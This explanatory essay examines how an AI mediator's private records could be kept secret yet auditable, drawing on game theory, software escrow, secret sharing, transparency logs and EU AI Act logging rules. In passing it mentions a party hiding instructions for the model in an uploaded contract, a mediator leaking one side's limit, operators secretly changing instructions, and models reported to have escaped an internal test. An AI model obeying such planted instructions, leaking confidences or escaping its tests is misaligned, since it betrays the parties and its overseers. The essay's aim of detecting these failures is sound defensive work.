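The Singapore guide permits putting caucus disclosures into an AI tool only as an exception, but an AI mediator requires this in every caucus. To meet the same standard, its operator would need an audited system and the consent of both Aster and Birch. The guide also tells mediators to keep significant prompts on file, which conflicts with the older practice of destroying notes. If a prompt included Aster's limit, a mediator working under WIPO's rules would normally have to delete that prompt when the mediation ended.

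### How an unreliable pigeon helps people tell the truth

The lawyers' case for secrecy depends on how people feel about being overheard. The economist Roger Myerson found a reason for secrecy that applies even to perfectly rational parties. *Noisy talk* (2007) traces the idea to his 1991 book, which describes a game where one player can send a message only by a carrier pigeon that arrives half the time.

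*An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs for a game of this kind. A sender knows whether the world is in state A or B, which are equally likely. A receiver does not know, and must choose X, Y or Z. The sender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If messages always arrived, a receiver that believed them would choose X when told the state was A and Z when told it was B. But a sender in state B gets 1 from X and nothing from Z, so it would claim to be in state A. The receiver expects this, so it ignores the message and chooses Y, which gives it 2 in either state.

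Now suppose the sender has only the pigeon, and releases it only in state A. If the bird arrives, the receiver chooses X. If no bird arrives, the state is B with probability two thirds, since the pigeon may have been lost on the way. Y and Z are then equally good for the receiver, so it can choose Y. A sender in state B gets 2 by staying quiet and would average only 1.5 by releasing the pigeon, so it has no reason to lie. The receiver's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25 and the sender's from 1 to 1.5, because silence no longer reveals that the state is B.

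### A mediator who withholds on purpose

A mediator can create the same uncertainty deliberately. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models two players who must divide a pie worth 1. Each is either strong or weak and knows only its own type. If they fight, the pie shrinks. Two players of the same type then share the rest equally, while a strong player takes more than a weak one. Before any fight, each player privately tells the mediator its type. The mediator then proposes a split or walks away, and the players fight unless both accept a proposal. The model is about war, but the fight could also be a strike or a trial.

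Suppose half of all players are strong, a fight leaves 0.7 of the pie, and a strong player takes everything that is left when it fights a weak one. Fighting is worth 0.7 to a strong player against a weak rival and 0.35 against a strong one, or 0.525 on average. A strong player that knew nothing about its rival would therefore refuse an equal split. If that were the only offer, three quarters of pairs would fight.

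The mediator can do much better, but it has to satisfy both strong and weak players. It proposes an equal split to an unequal pair with probability *a*, and a 0.7 to 0.3 split otherwise. It proposes an equal split to two strong players with probability *s*, and walks away otherwise. It always proposes an equal split to two weak players.

A strong player must be willing to accept half. By fighting, it would gain 0.2 if its rival were weak and lose 0.15 if its rival were strong. Since both types are equally common, it accepts if

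0.2*a* ≤ 0.15*s*.

A weak player must be willing to admit that it is weak. If it does, it gets 0.5 against a weak rival and, on average, 0.3 + 0.2*a* against a strong one, which comes to 0.4 + 0.1*a* overall. If it pretends to be strong, it averages 0.7 − 0.2*a* against a weak rival. Against a strong rival it gets 0.5 with probability *s*, and nothing when the mediator walks away, because it loses the fight. The lie is worth 0.35 − 0.1*a* + 0.25*s* overall, so the weak player tells the truth if

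0.25*s* ≤ 0.05 + 0.2*a*.

Only strong pairs fight, so the mediator minimizes conflict by making *s* as large as possible. The maximum is *s* = 0.5, reached when both conditions hold exactly, with *a* = 0.375. Strong pairs are a quarter of all pairs and half of them fight, so conflict occurs in 12.5% of cases.

If each side can read the other's report before accepting, a strong player that sees a weak rival refuses anything under 0.7. This forces *a* to zero, and the weak player's condition then limits *s* to at most 0.2. The mediator therefore has to walk away from 80% of strong pairs, and conflict rises to 20%.

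| Pair | Share of pairs | Reports stay private | Each side reads the other's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak | 25% | Equal split | Equal split |
| One strong, one weak | 50% | 0.7 to 0.3 in 62.5% of cases, otherwise an equal split | Always 0.7 to 0.3 |
| Both strong | 25% | Equal split in half of cases, otherwise conflict | Equal split in 20% of cases, otherwise conflict |
| Conflict overall | | 12.5% | 20% |

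The players tell the truth under both arrangements. Showing each side the other's reports does harm because the mediator then needs more fights to deter weak players from lying. Hörner and colleagues also checked equilibria in which players who talk directly sometimes lie, and found that these did worse than private mediation, at least when the talks were simple.

Even a small leak would upset the private arrangement. A strong player offered half believes that its rival is weak with probability 3/7, so fighting is worth exactly 0.5, the same as the offer. Any hint in a log that the rival was probably weak would make the strong player refuse. But the players know the mediator's probabilities from the start and only the reports are secret, so this argument is no reason to hide the mediator's general instructions from Aster and Birch.

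In this example, secrecy helps weak players and hurts strong ones. Weak players average 0.4375 with private reports and 0.4 with open ones, while strong players average 0.525 with private reports and 0.54 with open ones. A company confident of its position might therefore demand an open record in the name of fairness when it expects a better deal from one. The parties would be wise to agree on the access rule before anyone knows who is strong.

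### Where the argument runs out

With the other numbers unchanged, private reports beat open ones only in a fairly narrow range, when between 40% and about 57% of players are strong. Below that range, the best open arrangement does just as well. Above it, even strong players would accept an equal split without any reports.

The mediator must also be able to commit to walking away. When two players both say they are strong, an equal split would give each of them 0.5 instead of the 0.35 they would get from fighting, so a mediator who wants peace will be tempted to propose it every time. But if weak players expect that, they will all claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues argue that a mediator unable to make this commitment may do no better than direct talks. In theory, software could commit more credibly than a person, since its operator could publish the rule and show that the program follows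 it, but a company that sells settlements has little reason to build such a program. Adri lets the parties consider up to fifteen proposals, so it seems more likely to keep trying than to walk away. In *Mediating Conflict in the Lab*, Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila (2020) found that players were more honest with a computer mediator that did walk away, but fought about as often as they did without one.

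A more serious difficulty for Aster and Birch is that the result depends on the kind of secret. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute*, studied disputes where each side's secret is its own cost of fighting. In their example, one country makes a final offer to another, whose cost of war is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.5. Suppose the first country would win a war 40% of the time, at a cost of 0.1. It can offer its rival half of what is in dispute, which either type would accept, or a tenth, which only the high-cost type would accept. The smaller offer gives the first country 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for the larger one, so it makes the smaller offer, and half the time there is a war.

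A mediator can't improve on this. If it passes on what it hears, a high-cost country that admits the truth gets a tenth of the pie instead of half, so it lies to the mediator as readily as it would to its rival. If the mediator keeps quiet, the first country knows no more than before and makes the same greedy offer. Fey and Ramsay prove more generally that a mediator who knows only what the two sides say can achieve nothing that direct talks could not, provided each side can reject any settlement that is worse for it than fighting. They also reanalysed data on 688 international disputes and found that mediators who only carried information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

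The two results differ because only one kind of disclosure changes what a player expects to get from a fight. In the model of Hörner and colleagues, a strong player that has been offered half expects 0.5 from a fight. If it learns that its rival is weak, it expects 0.7 and rejects an offer it would have accepted. Learning that fighting would badly hurt a rival does not change what the player itself would get.

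Aster's limit of 4 million is a secret of the second kind, because it doesn't affect what Birch would have if the talks failed. Taken literally, the theorem suggests that a private channel is useless to them. But the proof requires both sides to announce their limits openly, follow a formula that picks the outcome, and reject any deal if either departs from it. Real companies may not be able to do this. If the formula gave 5 million and Birch demanded 4.05 million instead, Aster would have to refuse and give up a gain of 50,000. Hiding the limit protects Aster if it could not do that.

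The dispute over the damaged delivery is closer to the model of Hörner and colleagues. If Aster tells the mediator that it has lost its photographs of the intact goods, Birch's chances in court are better than Birch realises. If Birch read the admission, it might refuse an equal split that it would otherwise have accepted. Secrecy could prevent a trial but leave Birch with less than a court might have awarded it. Mediators generally accept that trade-off, and the drafters of the Uniform Mediation Act note that mediation is not essentially a way of finding the truth.

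### Before and after the settlement

The argument for secrecy applies mainly until the parties are bound by a decision. Hörner and colleagues compared their mediator with an arbitrator who can enforce one. In their worked example, the best arbitrator gives a strong player 0.625 against a weak one, the same as its average with the mediator. Conflict still occurs in 12.5% of cases, even though the arbitrator's decision reveals which player was weak. The strong player learns that it could have won more by fighting, but only after it has lost the option to fight.

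In this model, a mediator could open both reports after a binding settlement without making anyone less honest beforehand, because the model ends at settlement and the players care only about how they divide the pie. Mediation privilege normally continues after a settlement, so the law is stricter than the theory requires.

*AI Mediation*, from Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, describes a dispute over a broken lease in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the other side would pay no more than $120,000. The mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT for a figure and kept the answer to himself. Both sides agreed to accept it unseen if they could not settle, then resumed negotiating and signed at $270,000. They learned only afterwards that the figure was $275,000, and both remained satisfied. If the landlord had known the figure before signing, it could have refused anything less.

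Aster and Birch may well deal with each other again, in which case a later release can do harm. If Birch learns after signing that Aster would have taken 4 million, it will open next year's negotiation with that figure in mind. Aster can foresee this and may exaggerate its limit this year. If the talks fail, there is even less reason to open the private channels, because the parties may end up in court. Delayed release works best for a single deal that neither side can undo, and for information that loses its value quickly.

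### The rule applied to Aster and Birch

On this view, neither company would see the other's limit or any reasoning that mentions it, but both could still read the mediator's general instructions.

The mediator's proposals would need as much care as its log. Suppose its published instructions are to propose the midpoint of the two limits. Birch knows that its own limit is 6 million, so it can work out from a proposal of 5 million that Aster's is 4 million. The mediator could instead draw a price at random from the middle half of the range, between 4.5 and 5.5 million. If it then proposed 5 million, Birch could work out only that Aster's limit was between 2 million and about 4.7 million. This would protect Aster's limit better, but an unlucky draw could leave Aster up to half a million worse off than an even split.

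If the mediator never leaked anything, Aster would not need to fear that Birch would exploit an honest answer, but Aster could still get a better price by lying. Under the midpoint rule, claiming a limit of 4.5 million would raise the price from 5 million to 5.25 million. If both companies exaggerated too much, they would again miss a deal that suited them both.

Only the operator could read the whole record and check whether the mediator had followed its instructions. Intermediaries have sometimes abused that kind of secrecy. If the operator deleted the private channels after the signing, as WIPO's rules would normally require of a human mediator's notes, it could not later sell Birch's 6 million figure to another supplier. But if Aster later suspected that the mediator had leaked Aster's limit, the evidence would be gone, and the misconduct exception in the Uniform Mediation Act would be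 of little use.

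## The case for a neutral custodian who opens the record on set conditions

After the signing, the operator could leave the private channels under seal with a custodian instead of deleting them, in case Aster later needs to prove a leak. Software companies and their customers have long used this arrangement, called escrow, and their contracts already settle many of the questions that a mediator's record raises.

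A customer that licenses a program usually gets only the version a computer can run. The developer keeps the source code, the human-readable text a programmer needs to fix or change the program, because a rival could copy it. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in a guide to UK practice, the customer worries that the developer will go bankrupt or stop maintaining the program. The developer therefore deposits the code with an escrow agent, which releases it if either happens.

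SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000), the standard contract of a Californian escrow agent, sets out a typical procedure. The developer delivers the code in a sealed parcel and adds each new version within 30 days of releasing it. The customer can claim the parcel if the developer stops doing business, or if some other event shows "with reasonable certainty" that the developer can't or won't meet its obligations. SourceFile forwards the claim to the developer, which has 30 days to object. If it doesn't, the customer gets a copy and must keep it confidential. If the developer objects, SourceFile holds the parcel until both sides give it a joint written instruction or a court or arbitrator decides, so SourceFile never has to judge who is right. Other agreements may send a contested release to an independent expert, according to Al Tamimi's *Software escrow*.

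The deposit might turn out to be useless. SourceFile has no general duty to check that it contains the code, although the customer can pay for a full test. Pinsent Masons describes tests that range from taking a simple inventory to rebuilding the whole program from the deposit. When a program runs on rented servers, even complete code may not be enough, so Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* also requires the developer to deposit its access credentials.

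### From source code to a mediator's record

For a mediator, the operator would deposit the record, and either Aster or Birch could ask for it to be opened. But SourceFile's contract shouldn't be copied word for word. When an escrow agent releases source code, the company whose secret is released has received notice and had a chance to object. If Birch asked for the mediator's record, the operator would get the notice, but Aster would lose the secret. Both companies should therefore get notice of every request, and a failure to respond should never open a private channel. SourceFile's contract also lets it do nothing while any fee is unpaid, so an operator responsible for the fees could stall a complaint by not paying them.

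Thirty days is too long to wait for a deposit, because the operator could edit the log in the meantime. The operator could instead send each encrypted entry to the custodian within minutes, and send each company a hash of its own messages. Aster could then check that the custodian holds what Aster typed, without anyone reading it. Neither company could check the model's recorded reasoning this way, since neither has seen it. The deposit should also include access to the exact model version, in case somebody needs to rerun the mediation.

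The access rule then has to settle four things before either company confides anything.

- **Trigger.** Aster can't be expected to prove a leak before anyone opens the record, because the proof is in the record. A signed complaint that identifies a suspicious event should be enough, such as an offer of 4.05 million the day after Aster disclosed its limit. A general feeling of unfairness should not be.
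- **Reader.** A reviewer whom both companies have approved reads the record. The custodian only stores it.
- **Scope.** The reviewer opens the layers that bear on the complaint and leaves the rest sealed.
- **Form of the answer.** The companies receive either the text itself or only a finding, such as "no leak".

A reviewer's finding can also reveal a secret. If Birch could ask the reviewer anything, it could ask whether Aster's limit was below 5.5 million and then keep halving the range. Seven yes-or-no answers would identify the limit if it were one of the 91 multiples of 100,000 from 1 million to 10 million. The access rule should list the permitted questions and cap how often each company may ask them.

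### Splitting the key

A custodian with the only key could open the record whenever it liked. The parties can prevent this by splitting the key among several holders, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

Suppose the key is the number 42, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A computer picks a random slope, in this case 10, and draws the line

42 + 10*x* (modulo 97).

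"Modulo 97" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 97, so the numbers wrap around from 96 to 0 like the hours on a clock. The holders receive the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 52, 62 and 72. The key is the height at *x* = 0, which nobody receives.

Any two shares determine the line. For example, the first and third holders can see that it rises by 20 over two steps, so its slope is 10, and one step back from 52 gives the key, 42. The holder of 52 alone knows only that the key and the slope add up to 52, modulo 97. The key could be 42 with a slope of 10, or 90 with a slope of 59, because 90 + 59 is 149, which leaves 52 after subtracting 97. Each of the 97 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the holder learns nothing about the key. Real keys are much longer, but the method is the same. Using a curve instead of a line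 allows a higher threshold, such as three of five.

Giving one share each to Aster, Birch and the custodian creates a problem whether opening the record takes two shares or all three. If any two were enough, Aster and Birch could open it together, much as a joint instruction opens SourceFile's parcel, and Aster could open it with the custodian if Birch refused. But Birch could also open it with the help of just one dishonest employee at the custodian, and would then read that Aster will accept 4 million. Requiring all three shares would prevent this, but it would also let Birch veto any investigation of a leak in its favour.

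The solution is a separate key for each private channel, with neither company holding a share of the other's key. The mediator's reasoning also needs its own key, because it may include both companies' limits.

| Part of the record | Holders of the three shares, any two of whom can open it |
|---|---|
| Aster's private channel | Aster, the custodian, the reviewer |
| Birch's private channel | Birch, the custodian, the reviewer |
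| The mediator's reasoning | The custodian, the reviewer, a substitute reviewer |

Aster and the custodian can still open Aster's channel without the reviewer, but Aster already knows what it wrote there. If Aster suspects that Birch uploaded a contract with hidden instructions for the model, the custodian and the reviewer can check without Birch's help. Birch would now have to corrupt both the custodian and the reviewer to read Aster's limit.

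Anyone who combines two shares has a working key and might keep a copy. One remedy is to change keys often. *Proteus* (2026), a design for encrypted logs on personal devices, changes keys daily and switches to an unrelated key after each authorised opening, so an investigator who has read the entries from one period cannot read later ones. However, the times and sizes of entries remain visible. In a mediation, they might show that Aster wrote the mediator a long message an hour after Birch's last offer.

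### Openings that leave public evidence

Even with the key split, Aster can't tell whether the custodian and the reviewer have secretly opened its channel. Ryan (2017), in *Making Decryption Accountable*, recalls a bargain he made with his parents as a teenager. When he went out in the evening, he wrote down where he would be and left the note in a sealed envelope. His parents could open it if he failed to come home, and if he returned on time, he could check that it was still sealed.

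A digital file has no seal to tear, since anyone with the file and the key can decrypt a copy unnoticed. Ryan therefore locks the key inside a small hardware device, which decrypts a file only if the request already appears in a transparency log, an append-only public list. For Aster's channel, it would work like this:

1. The reviewer adds a request to the log, including a hash of the encrypted channel.
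2. The log's keeper supplies a hash of the whole updated log. It also supplies a proof that the request is in the log, and another that nobody has removed anything since the device last checked.
3. The device verifies both proofs, decrypts the channel and stores the new hash for next time.

Aster can search the log for the hash of its own channel. If the hashes would reveal too much to other readers, the log can instead show only how many files the device has opened.

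A dishonest log keeper could still show one version to the device and another to Aster. To expose such a split view, the device periodically signs its stored hash together with something nobody could have predicted, such as the date and that day's closing value of a stock exchange. Aster can check that the signed hash is consistent with the log it has seen. If the custodian stops letting Aster see the log or the signatures, Ryan advises assuming that the agreement has broken down.

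The scheme is fast enough for ordinary use. *Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that decryption took about 5.5 milliseconds with 300,000 entries in the log. But the scheme depends heavily on the device, which Ryan suggests an international coalition of companies might build together. In a version described in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023), several trustees hold shares of the key and check the log themselves, but the trustees are assumed to behave correctly. The evidence also has to survive if a company involved goes bankrupt, so *VAMS* (2018), a system for auditing access to confidential data, calls for keeping signed requests on servers that don't depend solely on whoever made the requests.

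Ryan's parents could give up any chance of reading the envelope by handing it back unopened, but the owner of Ryan's device can't prove that they have given up the ability to decrypt. When the agreed storage period ends, Aster has to trust the custodian to destroy the key.

American courts have a similar problem with secret surveillance orders. A judge may order a technology company to hand over a user's data and seal the order so that the suspect doesn't find out. The seals are meant to be temporary, but federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith has complained that courts often forget to lift them. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which the judge publishes a commitment to each order, along with the date when the seal expires. On that date, anyone can ask for the order and check it against the commitment. Investigators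 publish a commitment to each request they send to a company, plus a proof that it matches a judge's order. The company does the same for the data it returns.

Such a system would have helped against a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, who forged judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. No judge had issued those orders, so none would have published commitments to them, and the prosecutor could not have produced valid proofs. But the system would not detect an agreement between investigators and a company to publish nothing. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the courts, which can ask for the missing entries when somebody presents the data as evidence.

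A custodian could likewise publish a commitment to every record it holds and the date by which it must destroy that record. The reviewer would publish a commitment to each complaint it accepts, and the custodian would have to prove that each record it opened matched an accepted complaint. In a small industry, even a bare entry might reveal that Aster had complained. Frankle and colleagues' prototype can prove that a request matches one of up to 1,000 orders without showing which, and checking the proof takes about a third of a second. If the custodian and reviewer colluded, they could still skip the publication, as the investigators and the company could, unless a device like Ryan's controlled the key.

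### What the reviewer may take away

A reviewer who reads Aster's limit can't forget it. JAMS, an American company that provides private mediators and arbitrators, addressed much the same problem in the rules it adopted in 2024 for disputes about AI systems. By default, only experts, not the opposing party, may inspect the AI system. They do so in a secure environment that its owner sets up, and they may not remove anything. They answer the arbitrator's questions in a written report and testify at the hearing.

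The JAMS rule protects trade secrets well, but it leaves the owner in control of the inspection, so an operator accused of rewriting its log would also be the one supplying it. JAMS's *AI-on-AI Incidents* discusses OpenAI models that escaped an internal test and reached the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The essay points out that organisations have a strong incentive to describe their own decisions favourably. It recommends joint technical sessions with neutral experts, so that both sides can trust the account of what happened without proprietary details becoming public. With a custodian, the experts would also have a copy of the log that the operator could no longer change.

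Nuclear inspections go further in having a neutral party, not a rival, read the record. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its standard agreement with a country forbids it to pass what it learns to other governments, though it may give its governing board specific information the board needs to do its job. The agency may publish summaries only if the board decides to and the countries concerned agree. A country can object to a proposed inspector, and can insist that the agency examine especially sensitive designs on the country's own premises. Other governments mostly receive a conclusion, such as that all declared material remained in peaceful use. Under the nuclear test ban, by contrast, every member can have the raw data.

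The agency sometimes reports that it could not verify a country's declarations. A mediator's reviewer likewise needs a third answer besides "leak" and "no leak". If entries are missing, the reviewer should say that the record is incomplete, and the access rule should count the missing entries against the operator, which had the duty to deposit them. Aster and Birch should also be able to reject a reviewer with ties to either company, and to bar the chosen reviewer from advising anyone in their industry for a few years.

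### A regulator as custodian

A public authority could demand records without relying on a contract. The European Union's AI Act takes a step in this direction for systems it classes as high-risk. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* summarises the main duties. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 makes the provider, which develops the system, keep the logs, and Article 26(6) makes the deployer, which uses it, keep them for at least six months. The recording duty covers events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring the system, so an operator could arguably comply without storing what Aster said in private.

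Article 21 lets a national authority demand the logs from the provider if the authority gives its reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, also lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights request information through the national regulator, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer if necessary. The European Commission's AI Office directly supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model. If a company refuses an order to provide information, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

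The AI Act treats AI systems for resolving disputes as high-risk only if they help a court interpret facts and law or apply the law to the facts, or are used "in a similar way" in alternative dispute resolution. Under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the outcome must also have legal effects for the parties. *Clashing Frameworks* argues that the rule therefore matters most for arbitration, because other ways of settling disputes often have no such effects. The AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples of high-risk systems only from courts, such as software that drafts decisions in small claims, and excludes software that only transcribes hearings.

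A system like the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, which drafts awards, would very likely be high-risk if the association offered it in the EU. A mediator that only suggests a price to Aster and Birch probably would not be, because it doesn't apply the law. A mediator that predicts who would win in court over the damaged delivery is harder to classify, because it interprets the law but nothing binds the companies until they sign a settlement.

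The logging duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this group of systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private arbitration service launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties as long as its operator made no significant changes to the design.

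None of these articles gives the parties the log. Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly serious effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, so Aster might have to argue that an award violated its right to a fair hearing. ComplexDiscovery notes that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the article that defines high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear what a request could achieve before then. Even a good explanation of the award probably wouldn't reveal that somebody had changed the system's instructions halfway through the case.

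The companies under suspicion also keep the logs until the regulator asks for them, so a regulator with these powers is not quite a custodian. Six months may be too short a retention period. If Birch opens next year's negotiation with a suspiciously good guess at Aster's limit, this year's log may already be gone. Requiring operators to deposit their logs with a public registry would fix both problems, but governments are parties to many disputes, and a company in a dispute with one would have good reason to object.

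### A target and a temptation

Security experts have opposed stores of other people's encryption keys for decades. In 1997, Hal Abelson and ten other specialists criticised proposals to let the American government read encrypted messages using keys held by third parties. They argued that any such store would attract thieves, tempt the people who ran it and make the system more complicated and therefore less secure. A larger group, including most of the same people, repeated the warning in 2015. They added that well-designed systems now delete keys soon after use, so a thief who steals today's key cannot read last year's messages, and that guaranteed access would require somebody to keep those keys. They could also point to Greece, where intruders had used wiretapping functions built into a phone network to listen to about a hundred people, including the prime minister. Kleppmann (2021) proposes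 a compromise in *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, but writes that some people consider any compromise on the issue "tantamount to treason".

The objection is weaker for an AI mediator, because Abelson and his colleagues were defending messages that only the sender and the recipient could read. The mediator's operator can already read everything. If the operator deleted its copy after depositing the record with the custodian, the record would still be in only one place, and it would be better guarded there. But neither company can confirm the deletion, and if the operator keeps a copy, thieves would have two places to steal the record from. A custodian that serves twenty operators is also a more valuable target than any one of them.

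Splitting the keys helps considerably, because a thief who breaks into the custodian finds only shares that are useless on their own. This would help less if one reviewer held the matching shares for every case. If 1,000 reviewers handled 100 cases each, a thief who stole the shares held by the custodian and one reviewer could open 100 records instead of 100,000. Destroying the shares on a fixed date would reduce the number further. Publishing every opening deters insiders more than thieves, because a thief who extracted the key from Ryan's device could decrypt files without leaving a trace in the log.

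Ordinary carelessness may be just as dangerous. SourceFile may act on any email from a person "apparently authorized" to represent a client. That may be tolerable for source code after a bankruptcy, but an impostor emailing about Aster's channel could do irreversible damage. A custodian may also come to favor whoever pays it. Custodians and reviewers that often find leaks will lose business if operators choose them, so the parties should choose them from a list and pay fees that don't depend on the finding.

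### The rule applied to Aster and Birch

Aster and Birch would agree on the access rule before either typed in a limit. The custodian might keep the record for two years, long enough to cover the next annual negotiation, and then destroy it.

| Complaint | What the reviewer opens | What the companies receive |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator leaked Aster's limit | Aster's private channel and all messages to Birch | "Leak", "no leak" or "record incomplete" |
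| Birch hid instructions in an uploaded contract | Birch's uploads and the mediator's reasoning | A finding, plus the hidden text if there is any |
| The operator changed the mediator's instructions | The instructions and their hashes | The text of both versions, without either limit |
| The mediator favoured one side | Both limits, the reasoning and the proposals | Whether the proposals followed the published rule |

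For complaints like the last one, the reviewer has to see both limits, because nobody can tell whether 5.8 million was a lopsided proposal without them.

Suppose Aster reluctantly accepts Birch's offer of 4.05 million, then complains. The reviewer finds that the mediator told Birch the seller "has more room than it admits", and reports a leak. If the published rule was to propose the midpoint of the two limits, Aster should have received 5 million and could claim the 950,000 shortfall from the operator. Only Aster, the operator and the reviewer can know that amount. If Birch learned it, Birch could add it to the price it paid, which would give the midpoint, and then use its own limit to work out Aster's.

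If an AI arbitrator decides who pays for the damaged delivery, the reviewer's finding alone is not enough. If the reviewer discovers that Birch sent the arbitrator a private message about broken goods, Aster needs to read the message to answer it. The custodian then has a much smaller role, and might hold the draft award and the access list in case a party later claims that the human review was a sham.

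Parties to small disputes could afford this system if reviews were rare. If one dispute in 200 led to a $5,000 review, a $25 charge on every dispute would cover the cost. That charge is tolerable on top of a $299 mediation.

A finding of "no leak" would cover only what the operator had deposited. If one of the operator's employees read Aster's limit on a screen and phoned Birch, the messages in the record would show no sign of the leak. The access list might show that the employee had opened the file, but only if the operator's own software had recorded it accurately.

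## The case for publishing proofs of the record but not its contents

If a custodian holds the record, Aster has to trust people it can't watch at work. The operator could instead keep the record private and, during the mediation, publish short values that would no longer match it if any entry were changed. Anyone could then check that the operator hasn't altered the record since, and each company could prove what its own messages said without asking for permission. The technique comes from web security, which adopted it after a break-in at a Dutch company in 2011.

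### The DigiNotar break-in

When a browser connects to google.com, the site presents a certificate, which is a statement that a public key belongs to that address, signed by a company called a certificate authority. Browsers trust many authorities, and in 2011 any of them could issue a certificate for almost any address without its owner finding out.

DigiNotar was one such authority. An intruder used its systems to issue a certificate for google.com, and for weeks somebody used it to intercept traffic meant for Google. The attack affected about 300,000 people, almost all of them in Iran, according to Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated. Their browsers showed no warning because the certificate carried DigiNotar's real signature.

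Laurie recounts in *Certificate Transparency* that DigiNotar had known about the break-in since at least 19 July, but that the false certificate became public only on 28 August. The company was bankrupt by 20 September. The intruder had issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates, and nobody may ever know the full number because DigiNotar had no record of some of them. Parts of the logs on some of its servers were missing, and the SANS Internet Storm Center reported that somebody had deleted them.

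Certificate Transparency, the system that engineers at Google designed in response, takes the list of certificates out of the authority's sole control. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the certificate within a fixed time. Google's browser, Chrome, rejects a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. At least two different organisations must run those logs. Google can then search the logs for certificates that name google.com and that it never requested. Somebody has to do this searching because the logs do not spot false certificates themselves, as Laurie, Messeri and Stradling point out in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*.

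That document is an experimental successor to the original 2013 standard, but large logs have moved to a different format, static-ct-api, which stores the log as ordinary files. Chrome announced in February 2025 that it would accept such logs. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, has since closed its older logs and runs only the new kind, according to its page *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*. Ayer (2026) announced version 1.1.0 of the format in March 2026, in *static-ct-api v1.1.0*. All these formats use a hash tree.

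### A tree of eight entries

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, fixes the contents of a list while letting someone check a single entry without seeing the others. Publishing one hash of the whole list would be simpler, but then nobody could check an entry without seeing all the rest. Suppose a log has eight entries. The operator hashes each one to get H1 to H8. It then joins H1 and H2 end to end and hashes the result to get H1–2, and does the same for the other pairs. It repeats the step until one hash, the root, remains.

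| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Root | H1–8 |
| Halves | H1–4, H5–8 |
| Pairs | H1–2, H3–4, H5–6, H7–8 |
| Single entries | H1, H2, H3, H4, H5, H6, H7, H8 |

The operator signs the root together with the number of entries and publishes the result, called a checkpoint. Changing one comma in entry 3 would change H3, H3–4, H1–4 and the root.

Suppose entry 3 belongs to Aster, which wants to check that the log really includes it. The operator sends an inclusion proof of three hashes: H4, H1–2 and H5–8. Aster then does the following:

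1. It hashes entry 3 to get H3.
2. It combines H3 with H4 to get H3–4.
3. It combines H1–2 with H3–4 to get H1–4.
4. It combines H1–4 with H5–8 and compares the result with the published root.

If the operator had left entry 3 out, it would have to invent three hashes that produce the right root, which is impractical with a modern hash function. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes per hash.

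Aster also needs to know that the operator only ever adds entries. Suppose Aster saved a checkpoint when the log had six entries and the root was the hash of H1–4 and H5–6. When the log reaches eight entries, the operator sends a consistency proof containing H1–4, H5–6 and H7–8. Aster combines H1–4 with H5–6 and gets the old root. It then combines H5–6 with H7–8 to get H5–8, and H1–4 with H5–8 to get the new root. Since both roots are built from the same H1–4 and H5–6, the first six entries are unchanged. If the operator had rewritten entry 2, it could not find a value of H1–4 that produced both roots.

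### Two versions of one log

An operator could get around these proofs by keeping two logs. The mediator's instructions might be to propose the midpoint in the log shown to Aster, and to favour regular customers in the log shown to Birch. Each log would pass every inclusion and consistency check against its own root. Laurie and colleagues admit that such a split view can evade their audits, and conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party. *CTng* (Kong, 2026) still lists split views among the weaknesses of Certificate Transparency.

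Aster and Birch could catch the operator by comparing checkpoints, but negotiating rivals may not be in touch, and a court checking the log a year later also needs assurance. Independent witnesses can do the comparison for them. A witness is an outside organisation that keeps the last checkpoint it signed for each log. When the log grows, the operator sends the witness a new checkpoint and a consistency proof, and the witness co-signs only if the new version extends the old one. The companies' software ignores any checkpoint without enough co-signatures.

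Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* describes a working directory of encryption keys that requires signatures from two of three witnesses. To maintain two versions of the directory, its operator would need four signatures from three witnesses, so at least one witness would have to sign both. With a threshold of three out of ten, each version could have its own three witnesses, so no witness would have to sign both. Valsorda's remedy in that case is to show the log's monitors a version signed by at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight overlaps with any group of three.

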